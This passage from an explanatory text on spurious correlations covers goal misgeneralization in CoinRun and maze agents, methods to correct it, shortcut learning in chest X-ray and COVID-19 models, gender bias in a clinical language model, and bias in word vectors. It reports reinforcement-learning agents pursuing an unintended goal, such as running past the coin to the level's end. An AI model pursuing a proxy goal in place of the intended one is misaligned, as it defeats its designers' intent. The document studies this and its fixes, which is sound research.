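In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training and tested their agent on 50,000 levels where the coin had been moved. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them, but a program that only ran and jumped to the right collected it in 55.50%, because the coin is often in its path. The small difference could come entirely from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters. In one level, the agent jumped against the end wall indefinitely, with the coin in view behind it.

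### Two goals that earn the same reward

"Reach the coin" and "reach the end" give different rewards only in situations that never occurred in training.

| Situation | Reward for reaching the coin | Reward for reaching the end | Occurs in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the end, with a coin there | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Before the end, with no coin there | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Before the end, with a coin there | 1 | 0 | No |
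| At the end, with no coin there | 0 | 1 | No |

This is complete confounding, where the intended feature and the spurious one always occur together. Suppose we give each training level i a weight wᵢ, to make some levels count for more. However the agent plays, the two goals earn it the same reward on every level, so

Σ wᵢ R_coin(i) = Σ wᵢ R_end(i)

for any choice of weights. Group-robust training, which worked on Waterbirds, fails here too because the groups it would need to favour are empty.

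Nothing in the agent's training favoured the coin over the end of the level, so one could object that the agent made no mistake. Koch and colleagues accept that the two goals were indistinguishable in training, but reply that this is what makes the problem hard. Complex environments contain many proxies that correlate with the reward in training and may not do so elsewhere.

When training gives no evidence to distinguish between two goals, the agent's inductive bias determines which one it learns. Koch and colleagues suspect that the agent learned to run to the end because "move right" is such a simple rule for choosing actions. In another of their experiments, the agent could not rely on position. They trained it to find a yellow gem in a maze and then made it choose between a yellow star and a red gem. It went for the star, which looks like a preference for colour over shape. *Colour versus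 Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) traced such preferences to the way the agents detected colour. Screens make colours from red, green and blue channels, and the agents had learned to detect their target through just one of these. Which one they used could change with the random seed, the number that sets a network's starting weights and other chance events in training.

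Earlier training also affects which objects an agent seeks. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to seek an object of one colour and shape, then trained most of them to seek a second object. They then had each agent choose between two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects. The choices were fairly consistent. The researchers scored each object for each agent, and the scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs not used to calculate them. Shape generally counted for more than colour, and agents continued to favour features of their first target after training on the second.

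### Moving the coin in some training levels

The most direct safeguard is to add levels to the training data where the coin is not at the end. Koch and colleagues trained further agents with the coin placed randomly in 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% of the levels. The agents ignored the coin less often as this share rose, and 2% was enough to remove most of the failures. In a replication described in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins scattered over only the last 20% of the level learned to collect them anywhere.

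A small share is not always enough. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, built three maze games with a similar conflict between goals. With ordinary training, agents learned the intended goal in two of the games only when the goals required different behavior in about 10% of levels. In the third game, about 1% was enough. As with the backgrounds in Waterbirds, the designers also have to suspect the problem in advance.

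### Learning both rules and asking a person

Instead of hoping that training finds the right rule, one can train a model to find several and let a person choose. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, developed this method for classifiers. Suppose every cow in the training pictures stands on grass and every camel on sand. The method has three steps:

1. Train a network with two or more output layers, called heads, each of which must classify the labelled training pictures correctly.
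2. At the same time, run the heads on unlabelled pictures from the new setting and penalize them if one head's answers help to predict another's.
3. Find the new pictures on which the heads disagree most, such as a cow in a desert. Ask a person to label a few, and keep the head that gets the most right.

The training objective is

training error + λ₁ × mutual information + λ₂ × imbalance,

added up over the heads or pairs of heads. Mutual information measures how much one head's answers reveal about another's. The last term stops a head from giving every new picture the same label, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each penalty counts. The method penalizes mutual information instead of rewarding disagreement because a head that always contradicts another would be using the same feature in reverse.

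The researchers tested the method on Waterbirds after removing every mismatched bird from the labelled training data. The method reached 82.4% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 34.8% for two networks trained independently. It also did better with 4 labelled pictures from the new setting than last-layer retraining did with 128.

The unlabelled pictures have to include cases where only one of the features is present, though, and in suitable proportions. Suppose new data contain all four situations in the coin table equally often. Knowing whether an agent has reached the coin then tells us nothing about whether it has reached the end, so the mutual information is zero and the method can learn both rules. If the data contain only the first two situations, the rules never disagree, so the data cannot distinguish them. If they contain only the last two, the rules always give opposite answers,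 so the mutual information is as high as possible and the method rejects the pair it should find. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) found this pattern in experiments. The method recovered both rules from balanced data but missed the true one when the spurious feature was inversely correlated with the true feature in the unlabelled data. Adding more heads did not solve the problem.

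Armstrong and colleagues applied a similar idea, which they call concept extrapolation, to CoinRun. Their agent first learned from ordinary levels which situations brought a reward. It then explored 50 levels where the coin had been moved, without receiving any reward, and recorded the first 50 steps of each. Their algorithm used these recordings to produce two candidate reward functions, which turned out to correspond to reaching the end and reaching the coin. A person could then look at one typical picture for each and choose the right one. After the person chose the coin, the agent trained for another 100,000 steps on the new kind of level, using its own estimate of the reward. A "prudent" version pursued the average of the two rewards without this human choice.

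| Agent | Levels in which it collected the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| Prudent version | 65.42% |
| After one human choice | 71.70% |

The agent that had received the human choice also turned back for coins it had passed, so it was no longer collecting them only by accident. But it still failed in more than a quarter of the levels, and without results for an agent trained on the true reward in such levels, it is hard to tell how many of these failures came from pursuing the wrong goal and how many from a lack of skill. The algorithm is also proprietary, which makes the result hard to check. Asking a person worked well partly because two pictures were enough to explain the choice, but many goals are harder to show in a picture.

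### Letting an opponent choose the levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues use an opponent to find the levels that reveal a wrong goal. The opponent looks for levels where the agent has high regret, meaning that it earns much less than the best possible agent would. If V(π, θ) is the expected reward of agent π on level θ, its regret is

G(π, θ) = max over π′ of V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ).

Minimax-regret training minimizes the agent's regret on the levels an opponent picks to make that regret as high as possible, whereas ordinary training maximizes average reward on a fixed mix of levels.

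Suppose a mouse must find cheese that lies in the corner of the maze in 99% of levels, and the reward for each level is between 0 and 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.02 of the best average might never correct it. But an opponent who chooses the levels can put the cheese elsewhere every time, and the loss can then approach 1. The researchers prove that ordinary training can produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal if the share of levels that distinguish the right goal from the wrong one is no larger than ε, the error that training tolerates. They also prove that an agent within ε of the best minimax regret is within ε of the best possible reward on any mix of the levels open to the opponent.

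In practice, the opponent keeps a store of levels. It repeatedly samples new ones, estimates the agent's regret on them and keeps those with the highest regret for further training. A more advanced version, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to the stored levels. In the game with cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods learned the right goal when 1% of the underlying levels had the cheese elsewhere, while ordinary training needed 10%. ACCEL with exactly calculated regret succeeded in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the right goal from the wrong one.

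That exact calculation required a program that could solve every level, and realistic tasks rarely have one. The usual substitute compares the agent's current score with its highest past score on the level. This substitute failed in a game where the agent collects keys to open chests. Chests were scarce in the revealing levels, so the agent seldom reached a high score by chance, and the opponent underestimated the agent's regret. ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in this game.

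Minimax regret therefore does not remove complete confounding by itself. If no level in the underlying mix separates the goals, the opponent cannot select one. ACCEL could overcome this, but only when its random changes could move the cheese out of the corner. The reward also has to be correct in those rare levels. If the designers' reward program had only checked whether the character was at the end of the level, the opponent could not have detected that an agent was ignoring the coin.

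### Wrong category, wrong goal or both

An agent needs a category for coins to seek them, but it may recognize coins and still run past them. Its behaviour can help to identify its goal. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes that an agent intends an outcome if it would act differently were that outcome guaranteed. The ordinary CoinRun agent would still run to the end if the coin were guaranteed, so by this definition it did not intend to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in varied places would stop heading for the end, so it did intend to get the coin.

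The agent's critic had learned to value the wall at the end of the level, while its actor had learned to move right, so "reach the end" does not quite describe the agent's goal. Koch and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 pictures and found that they were much higher at the end of the level, while the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When they made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor ran straight through it in all 114 cases.

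Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found evidence that the category was missing too. They let a CoinRun agent request its next move from a better-trained agent whenever it was uncertain. It mostly requested help at the end wall, after passing the coin, and requesting help at random moments worked better. To find out why, they trained two controllers on levels with moved coins to decide when to request help. The controller given the screen image requested help 11.4% of the time when a coin was visible and never when none was. The controller given only the activity in the agent's second-to-last layer requested help 6.1% of the time with a coin visible and 13.4% without. It had learned to request help near ledges, where coins often lay.

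Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal activity does not represent the coin. That conclusion may be too strong. The controller learned from reward and could have failed to use a weak signal, and earlier layers might represent the coin. *Understanding RL Vision* analysed another CoinRun agent and found features that detected objects in the game, apparently including coins. That agent also ran past coins that were not at the end of the level.

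A maze agent from the same family of experiments clearly had the right category, cheese, but pursued it only in some circumstances. In training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top right 5 × 5 squares. In new mazes, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, and it was more likely to go to the cheese when it was nearby. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) found 11 channels, or grids of units, in one layer whose activity tracked the cheese's position. Raising just one of the layer's 32,768 activations often sent the agent to the corresponding place, as if the cheese were there.

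The difference may come from training. Tracking the cheese can help a network reach it when its position varies, even within a small region, but an agent can reach a coin that is always at the end wall just by running there. To test this in CoinRun, researchers could train agents with different ranges of coin positions, look for network activity that tracks the coin's position, and alter that activity to see whether the agent changes course.

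## Chest X-ray models that recognize the hospital

Confounding like that in CoinRun can also arise by accident in medical data. If most of the sick patients come from one hospital and most of the healthy ones from another, a model can score well by telling the hospitals apart. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues found this in networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, 2018).

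### Accuracy at home and elsewhere

The researchers used 158,323 X-rays from three American hospital systems.

| Hospital system | X-rays | Share with pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 42,396 | 34.2% |
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 112,120 | 1.2% |
| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 1.0% |

The high rate at Mount Sinai has at least two likely causes. Most of its X-rays came from portable machines, which staff use for patients too ill to travel to the radiology department. The program that labelled its images counted a case as positive whenever the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

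The researchers trained a convolutional network on images from Mount Sinai, the NIH or both, and tested it on new patients. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Trained on | Mount Sinai patients | NIH patients | Both together | Indiana patients |
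|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The networks trained at a single hospital did worse at the other one. The network trained on both seemed much better when patients from the two hospitals were mixed, but within each hospital it was about as good as the network trained there. Its advantage came almost entirely from ranking Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients. A rule that ignored the X-rays and assigned each patient their hospital's average pneumonia rate scored 0.861 on the same mixture.

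The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.815 in Indiana, so its score of 0.931 exaggerated how well it would work elsewhere. Pooling the data may still have done no harm, because 0.815 was the best result in Indiana, although Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the margins of error overlap.

Another network, trained to identify the hospital system, was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. To find out which parts of an image revealed the hospital, the researchers divided each image into a grid of 49 regions and calculated how strongly each region indicated the NIH. In a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of about 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The corners were especially informative because radiographers place a metal token there to mark the patient's left or right side, and the token's style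 differs between hospitals.

The problem can also occur when a model is trained and used at a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish X-rays taken in the emergency department from those taken on inpatient wards without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% of portable X-rays, compared with 32.8% in the emergency department). The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images themselves.

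### How a hospital becomes a sign of disease

Zech and colleagues also varied the confounding directly. They drew 10,000 patients from each of the two large hospital systems and changed how the 1,000 pneumonia cases were split between them.

| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 990 | 9,010 |
| NIH | 10 | 9,990 |

Suppose a rule gives every Mount Sinai patient a high score and every NIH patient a low one. It gives high scores to 990 of the 1,000 sick patients and low scores to 9,990 of the 19,000 healthy ones. If ties count as half, its AUC is

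½ × (990/1,000 + 9,990/19,000) ≈ 0.76,

without any information about the patients' lungs.

A network that also examines the lungs can combine evidence from the lungs with evidence about the hospital. Based on the hospital alone, the odds of pneumonia are 990 to 9,010, or about 0.11, for a Mount Sinai patient and 10 to 9,990, or about 0.001, for an NIH patient. If one patient from each hospital has the same faint shadow on the lungs, and such shadows are ten times as common in people with pneumonia as in people without it, the odds rise to 1.1 and 0.01. The probability of pneumonia is then about 52% for the Mount Sinai patient and 1% for the NIH patient.

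This calculation is correct for these 20,000 patients, so training reinforces it. The network isn't given the hospital's name, so it relies on traces of the hospital in the image, such as the token or the effects of a machine's processing, and learns to treat them as evidence of pneumonia. Sampling bias thus produces a faulty learned category, "pneumonia or a Mount Sinai X-ray". If a third hospital's machines produced similar traces, its healthy patients would get higher scores too.

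The experiment confirmed that networks exploit the difference.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC, new patients from both | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

Balancing the data closed the gap between performance at the training hospitals and performance outside them. It also produced the lowest score at the training hospitals, so developers who tested only there would have rejected the balanced network. The Indiana scores are imprecise (the 0.641 could plausibly be from 0.55 to 0.73), but the gap appears whichever hospital has more pneumonia. Balancing two hospitals does not balance the departments inside them, and it requires both sick and healthy patients from each hospital.

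### COVID-19 detectors with no overlap between sources

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many research teams took all their positive X-rays from one collection and all their negative ones from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) copied this approach to see what the resulting networks learned, in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their first dataset combined positive images from an online collection, many cut out of scientific papers, with negative images from the NIH. Their second came entirely from the Valencia region of Spain, but the negative images were from one hospital and the positive ones were from several, taken at a different time.

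| Trained on | AUC, new images from the same dataset | AUC, the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Online collection and NIH | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Valencia region | 0.995 | 0.70 |

Since guessing gives 0.5, the first network lost about half its advantage over chance. Taking all the images from one region did not help. The researchers also considered less troubling explanations, but simpler networks had the same problem, and so did networks trained on Valencia images labeled positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

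To find the cues, they used an attribution method called expected gradients. It gradually turns a reference image, x′, into the image to be explained, x, and records how much each dot affects the network's output, f, along the way. The importance of dot i is

φᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ],

where E is the average over many reference images and over values of α between 0 and 1. The resulting maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted left-right markers, arrows that journal authors had drawn on the pictures, and the edges of the image.

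A map shows only where a network is sensitive, so the researchers also edited the images. When they gave a negative X-ray the marker from a positive one, the network's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%. Moving the shoulders in another negative image to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive images, also raised the estimate, but it stayed below 1%. Both changes had a much larger effect than moving random patches of the same size. These tests used only a few images, so they show that the cues can affect the network's estimate but not how often they determine its prediction.

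In a 2021 news article from the University of Washington's Allen School, Janizek said that existing corrections work for weaker associations between disease and data source, but not when the two match perfectly. For example, methods that make a model ignore the source would then also make it ignore the disease.

### Hiding the markers and testing elsewhere

The results from the NIH images suggest that covering the markers would achieve little, since most parts of the picture identify the hospital. In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Bassi and Attux tried a more thorough repair, using one network to pick out the lungs and a second to classify them. Their attribution maps matched the areas that radiologists considered important, but the two researchers still found signs of dataset bias.

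Some cues, such as sharpness and contrast, are spread over the whole image, including the lungs. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used classifiers that each respond to one kind of shortcut. The classifiers for sharpness and contrast could separate positive from negative cases in COVIDx, an early public dataset, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. Careful collection can therefore prevent at least these shortcuts. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* presents a program that helps with checking by summarizing a large dataset before training and suggesting which images a person should review.

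Testing at outside hospitals exposed the failures described above, but it can miss shortcuts that work at every hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that in images from new hospitals, networks could still recognize a patient's sex and whether the rays had passed through the body from front to back or back to front. If more men than women have COVID-19 at both the training hospital and the outside one, a network that relies partly on sex will pass the outside test. They also found that patients' positions differed between positive and negative images in much the same way in both datasets. Some of the 0.76 may therefore be spurious too, and they concluded that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of their networks' performance.

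Chest drains are another widespread cue. Doctors insert these tubes to treat a collapsed lung, so many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" show patients who have already been treated. In an earlier study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, a network trained on NIH images had an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. Such a network could pass a test at any hospital that uses drains. Zech and colleagues warn that in an emergency department it might miss collapsed lungs in untreated patients, who don't yet have a drain.

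### Shortcuts in models trained without diagnoses

Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large model trained on general data that others adapt to their own tasks. Its training often uses no diagnostic labels, but *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) found that it can still learn shortcuts to a diagnosis. Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language.

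The researchers used PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on medical images and their captions. They trained a classifier on its representations to detect COVID-19, using 342 positive and 193 negative images from the same online collection that DeGrave and colleagues used, and 2,597 negative images from the NIH. Its accuracy, averaged over positive and negative cases, was 88.6%. It classified every NIH image correctly but raised a false alarm for 40% of the healthy patients from the online collection. The overall false alarm rate was only 14% because most of the negative test images came from the NIH.

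To see whether the fault was already present in PubMedCLIP, the researchers examined which pairs of images it represents as similar. The similarity of two images is the sum, over all units k, of the unit's activity for one image times its activity for the other:

y = Σₖ Φₖ(x) Φₖ(x′).

Suppose one unit responds to printed text with an activity of 3 in both images, and another responds to cloudy lungs with an activity of 1 in both. The similarity is 9 + 1 = 10, and 90% of it comes from the text. Real units are not so easy to name, so the method, BiLRP, traces each unit's activity back through the layers to the parts of the image that caused it. It then multiplies the two maps for each unit and adds up the results:

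BiLRP(y) = Σₖ LRP(Φₖ(x)) ⊗ LRP(Φₖ(x′)).

Here LRP is the map for one image, and ⊗ pairs every part of the first image with every part of the second. The result shows which pairs of parts make the images similar. For COVID-19 images, these pairs were mainly pieces of text printed on the X-rays. The method worked without labels showing where the images came from. Developers would need those labels to notice the uneven false alarms.

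Ordinary photographs gave similar results. CLIP matched pictures of garbage trucks partly by a logo in the corner. When the researchers added the logo to every picture, the accuracy of a CLIP-based classifier at recognizing types of truck fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. Two other models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, did not use the logo but matched pictures of fish by the people holding them.

Kauffmann and colleagues attribute such shortcuts more to the training method than to the data. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, and printed text in a picture often helps predict the caption. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to recognize two crops of the same picture, and a person in the middle tends to appear in both. The argument is more convincing for the photographs than for COVID-19. Three models treated the same photographs differently, but the COVID-19 classifier's own training data were also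 confounded.

A flaw in a foundation model can affect every classifier built on it, so the researchers tried to correct the model itself. They removed the parts of an early layer in CLIP that responded most strongly to text. Accuracy on the trucks with added logos rose from 80.5% to 85.0%, and accuracy on the original pictures did not fall. The researchers did not try the correction on X-rays.

In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) examined how chest drains affect MedCLIP, another medical model of this kind. They attached 17 linear probes to successive stages of its image network and trained them to detect collapsed lungs in NIH images. The last probe scored 0.840 on images with drains and 0.812 on images without, a much smaller gap than the earlier network's. In the later layers, the probes' estimates moved further from 50% for healthy patients with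 drains than for those without. This fits earlier experiments with artificial shortcuts confined to one part of the image.

This is weak evidence of a shortcut in MedCLIP itself, since the probes were trained on data in which drains and collapsed lungs often occur together. The labels are also unreliable, and labelling errors can hide a shortcut or make one seem to exist. When the researchers inspected five images of patients without a collapsed lung, three that software had labelled "no drain" showed a drain. They also found a skull X-ray labelled with lung diseases in a Spanish dataset.

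### Race, sex and age in the image

Neural networks can predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, although clinicians cannot. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) reviews this finding alongside evidence that X-ray classifiers more often miss disease in patients who are female, young, Black or on low incomes. Models also represent sex, age and race in ways related to these disparities. They may therefore be using demographics as a shortcut, but a model can represent race without using it for a diagnosis, and it can make unequal errors for other reasons, such as poorer labels for one group.

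Askari and Golnari tested the connection by applying concept erasure to the representations of three existing image models, jointly removing whatever a linear probe could use to predict race, sex or age. They then trained new classifiers on the altered representations. Their main measure was the underdiagnosis rate, the share of patients with disease whom the classifier labels healthy. Erasure narrowed the gaps in this rate between age groups. The researchers calculated the erasure using all their patients, including those in the test set, so the experiment tested the cause but did not produce a correction ready for use.

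Erasure did not protect privacy. Someone with access to a classifier can sometimes work out whether a particular patient's X-ray was in its training data. In all 72 comparisons on one of the two datasets, how easily this could be done had practically no relationship to how clearly the model represented the patient's race, sex or age. The type of classifier mattered much more. On one model's representations, the AUC for identifying training patients was 0.694 with a linear classifier and 0.907 with a small neural network, although the two were about equally good at diagnosis.

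Earlier work in the same review found that gaps between groups at one hospital need not appear at another, which makes them hard to fix with one correction for all hospitals. Suppose a hospital usually scans older patients in bed with a portable machine and younger patients standing up. A model that treats traces of the portable machine as a sign of disease will miss more disease in the younger patients. The hospital could fix this by raising all younger patients' scores. At a second hospital, which scans everyone on the same machine, the gap would not exist, and the same correction would cause false alarms in younger patients.

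### Steering a model that reads clinical notes

Language models that read clinical notes can also respond to irrelevant details about a patient. In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, whether hospital discharge notes showed that a patient had each of 16 diseases. They asked each question twice about the same note, once calling the patient male and once female. The answer changed in 9.7% of cases for gout and 53.5% for high blood pressure. Some of these diseases are more common in one sex, but the task was to report what the note recorded, so at least one of two conflicting answers had to be wrong.

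Their correction uses no examples of the bias and does not need to know that gender is the problem. It applies the model's final step, which gives each possible next word a score, to the activity at every layer. The margin at a layer is the score for "Yes" minus the score for "No". The method compares the final margin with an early one, from around the layer where the model first clearly favours an answer, and chooses a correction, e:

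- If both margins favour the same answer and the final one is larger by more than a set threshold, e is the early margin, which reinforces the preference.
- If both favour "Yes" without such growth, e is minus the early margin, which opposes the preference.
- In all other cases e = 0.

When the model answers, its margin changes from m to

m′ = m + 2αe,

where α sets the strength of the correction. With α = 0.5 and a threshold of 0.5, as in the main experiment, typical cases would look like this.

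| Early margin | Final margin | Change to the margin |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | +5 | +2 |
| +2 | +1.8 | −2 |
| +2 | −1 | None |
| −2 | −2.1 | None |

In the second row, an answer with a margin of 1.8 would switch from "Yes" to "No". Such answers are opposed because wrong ones tended to be those whose margin stopped growing. Reinforcement can also correct errors, because the model sometimes gives a different answer from the one its layers favour.

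The method corrected 17.7% of the model's errors and made 1.3% of its correct answers wrong. Asking the model to reason step by step corrected 35.7% of errors but made 47.5% of correct answers wrong. The share of answers that changed with the patient's gender fell from 25.1% to 21.5% overall, and from 53.5% to 38.0% for high blood pressure. For two of the 16 diseases, hypertriglyceridemia (a high level of fat in the blood) and venous insufficiency, it rose by more than three percentage points.

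The corrections seemed to target the bias. They fixed 19.8% of the errors that disappeared when the patient's gender changed, but only 4.9% of the errors that occurred with both genders. Shifting every wrong answer towards the right one by the same amount fixed about 14% of each kind, so the gender-dependent errors were not simply easier to fix. After the corrections, more than a fifth of the answers still depended on the patient's gender. The method changes only the scores of a fixed set of answers, not how the model represents the patient, so it cannot correct open-ended text such as a written summary of the case.

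## Gender in word vectors and language models

Language models learn gender associations, like those that affected the answers about discharge notes, from their training text. Researchers first measured these associations in word vectors, which are lists of numbers that many language programs of the 2010s used to represent words.

### How neighbouring words become geometry

A program such as word2vec makes word vectors by learning to predict which words appear near each other in a large amount of text. It starts with random numbers for every word and adjusts them to improve its predictions. Words that appear in similar contexts, such as "nurse" and "surgeon", end up with similar numbers, even if they rarely occur in the same sentence.

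Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied vectors trained on Google News articles, with 300 numbers for each of 3 million words and phrases. The difference between two vectors often stands for a relationship. For example,

man − woman ≈ king − queen,

so a program can work out by arithmetic that man is to king as woman is to queen. The same arithmetic completes "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker".

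A toy example shows how facts about a society get into word vectors. Each vector lists how often a word appears near each of four others in a small collection of text.

| | Near "husband" | Near "wife" | Near "hospital" | Near "caring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| he | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| she | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| nurse | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| surgeon | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| receptionist | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| architect | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

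"He" minus "she" is (−3, 3, 0, 0), which has a length of √18, or about 4.24. To project a word onto this direction, we multiply the matching numbers, add up the products and divide by the length:

nurse: (3 × −3 + 1 × 3) / 4.24 ≈ −1.41

surgeon: (1 × −3 + 3 × 3) / 4.24 ≈ +1.41

"Nurse" therefore falls on the "she" side and "surgeon" on the "he" side. "Receptionist" and "architect" also get −1.41 and +1.41. "Nurse" is on the "she" side because the two words share neighbours, since the table doesn't record how often they appear next to each other.

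Counting how often gender words appear directly beside occupations would be less reliable, because writers often leave out what they expect readers to assume. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", so counting these pairs would make nursing look like a male occupation.

### Early measurements

A single pair of words is a noisy measure of gender, since "man" can also be a verb or an exclamation. So Bolukbasi and colleagues took the differences between ten pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father", and used principal component analysis to find the direction they had most in common. This direction explained most of the variation among the ten differences.

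The researchers projected occupations onto the line from "she" to "he". The most female occupations included "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist", and the most male included "maestro", "skipper" and "philosopher". Ten American crowd workers also judged whether each occupation was stereotypically male or female, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the projections. Vectors learned from web pages by a different program, GloVe, gave a similar order (a correlation of 0.81), so the pattern did not come from one newspaper collection or one training method.

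Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, compared word vectors with the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words into categories by pressing keys. Someone who associates men with careers will be quicker when male names and career words share a key. The researchers' version, the Word Embedding Association Test, replaces speed with the similarity between vectors. It uses two sets of target words, X and Y, such as male and female names, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as career and family words. The association of a single word w is

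s(w) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B,

where the cosine, cos, is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The size of the overall effect is

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / standard deviation of s over X and Y together.

A positive d means the male names are closer to careers, relative to family, than the female names are. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly, the vectors reproduced eight common results of the human test. For the association of flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones, Caliskan and colleagues report an effect of 1.50, compared with 1.35 in people. The associations are in the same direction, but the two numbers are not on the same scale, since one comes from angles and the other from reaction times.

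Later comparisons with people gave mixed results. Bhatia and Walasek (2023) say the test's predictions correlate only moderately with measured human attitudes, citing a figure of 0.26. Lewis and Lupyan (2020) compared 25 languages and found that the gender associations in each language's statistics strongly predicted its speakers' implicit associations, in data from more than 650,000 people. Language might shape people's associations, but language and associations could also both reflect who does which job in each country.

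### Error or accurate record

Caliskan and colleagues also compared the vectors with employment figures and found that an occupation's association with gender matched the actual shares of women and men in it. They call such associations "veridical", as distinct from morally neutral ones, such as those about insects, and problematic ones about race or gender. But an association can be both accurate and problematic. If a country's medical schools long refused women, vectors trained on its newspapers will accurately reflect the fact that most surgeons were men.

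Whether this is an error depends on how a program uses it. If a translation program has to choose a pronoun for an unnamed surgeon, the share of men among surgeons is relevant evidence. But if 80% of surgeons are men, a program that always picks the more likely pronoun will use "he" for every unnamed surgeon. The share of men is irrelevant once the program has enough information about the person.

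Bolukbasi and colleagues give a hypothetical example of the second kind. Someone searches for a computer science doctoral student at a university whose directory has 127 student pages, nearly identical except for the names. Word vectors place computing terms closer to male names, so a search engine that used them could rank John's page above Mary's. Every student in the directory is already listed as a computer science doctoral student, so the share of women in the field adds nothing useful to the search, and gender is a spurious feature. The ranking could also widen the gender gap it came from by making women in the field harder to find.

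One objection is that word vectors merely reflect society, so people should correct society rather than the vectors. Bolukbasi and colleagues reply that programs should at least not amplify society's biases. They accept that the original vectors might be useful where the statistics themselves matter, but recommend neutral ones in most cases.

### Removing the gender direction

Their correction has two main steps. The first, neutralizing, removes the gender direction from every word that is not gendered by definition. If g is the gender direction, with a length of 1, then a word's vector w becomes

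w′ = w − (w · g) g,

which they rescale to length 1. The second step, equalizing, adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that both are equally close to a neutral word like "babysit". This can remove useful distinctions, because English has the expression "to grandfather a regulation" but not "to grandmother" one.

Crowd workers judged 19% of the top 150 "she" and "he" analogies to be stereotyped before the correction and 6% after it. The "she" counterpart of "doctor" changed from "nurse" to "physician", and performance on standard tests of word meaning stayed almost the same.

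However, the toy example shows what this method leaves behind. Without the gender direction, and before rescaling, the vectors are as follows.

| | Near "husband" | Near "wife" | Near "hospital" | Near "caring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| surgeon | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| receptionist | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| architect | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

All four words are now exactly neutral between "he" and "she". But the last column still separates "nurse" and "receptionist" from "surgeon" and "architect". This is because "he" and "she" appeared near "caring" equally often, so the gender direction did not include it.

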